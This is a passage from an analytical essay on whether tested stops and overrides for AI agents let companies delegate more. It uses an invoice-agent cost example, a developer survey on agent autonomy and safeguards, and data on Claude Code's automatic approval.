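Built In's *Your AI Vendor Could Disappear Tomorrow. Is Your Team Ready?* recommends listing everything that depends on the supplier, training staff, and running a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imagined shutdown. It describes Pentagon contractors who spent months rebuilding what they had lost along with a single AI supplier. A tabletop exercise is cheap and can reveal a forgotten dependency, but only switching the agent off for a day will show how many invoices the clerks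 can handle without it.

### Whether a tested stop lets a company delegate more

Defenders of overrides reply that, despite these costs, overrides let companies use AI more freely as well as more safely. decodedbycounsel writes in *The Prophylactic Move* that "contained downside unlocks bolder deployment". Suppose letting the invoice agent pay small bills without approval would save €150 a month but carries a 1% monthly chance of a fault that costs €20,000. The average loss is €200 a month, so the company should keep the approvals. If a tested stop limits the damage to €2,000, the average loss falls to €20 a month and the company can let the agent pay.

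Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give coding agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% asked for more reliable agents, and 59% asked for limits on what the agent may do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo or contain its mistakes.

Developers who already gave agents more autonomy were no more likely to report using safeguards, and they more often reported approving actions without close review. The amount of autonomy depended far more on the developer than on the type of work, which suggests that habit matters more than risk. The survey therefore supports the claim that people want these protections before they delegate more, but not the claim that they wait for the protections before doing so.

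Anthropic offers some evidence that fewer interruptions go with more output. Among its business customers, users of Claude Code's automatic check submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). This does not show that the check caused the increase, because keen users may have adopted it first. Pull requests also vary in quality, so a higher number may not mean more useful work. The figure is also about automatic approval rather than stopping the system.

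A company can also lose the safety gained from a better stop by running more agents. If the invoice company runs ten such agents, each with the same risk, its average loss returns to €200 a month. That may be worthwhile, since the savings also rise tenfold, to €1,500. But if one fault can affect all ten agents at once, the company needs a stop that can halt them all in time, and a test on a single agent will not show whether it can.
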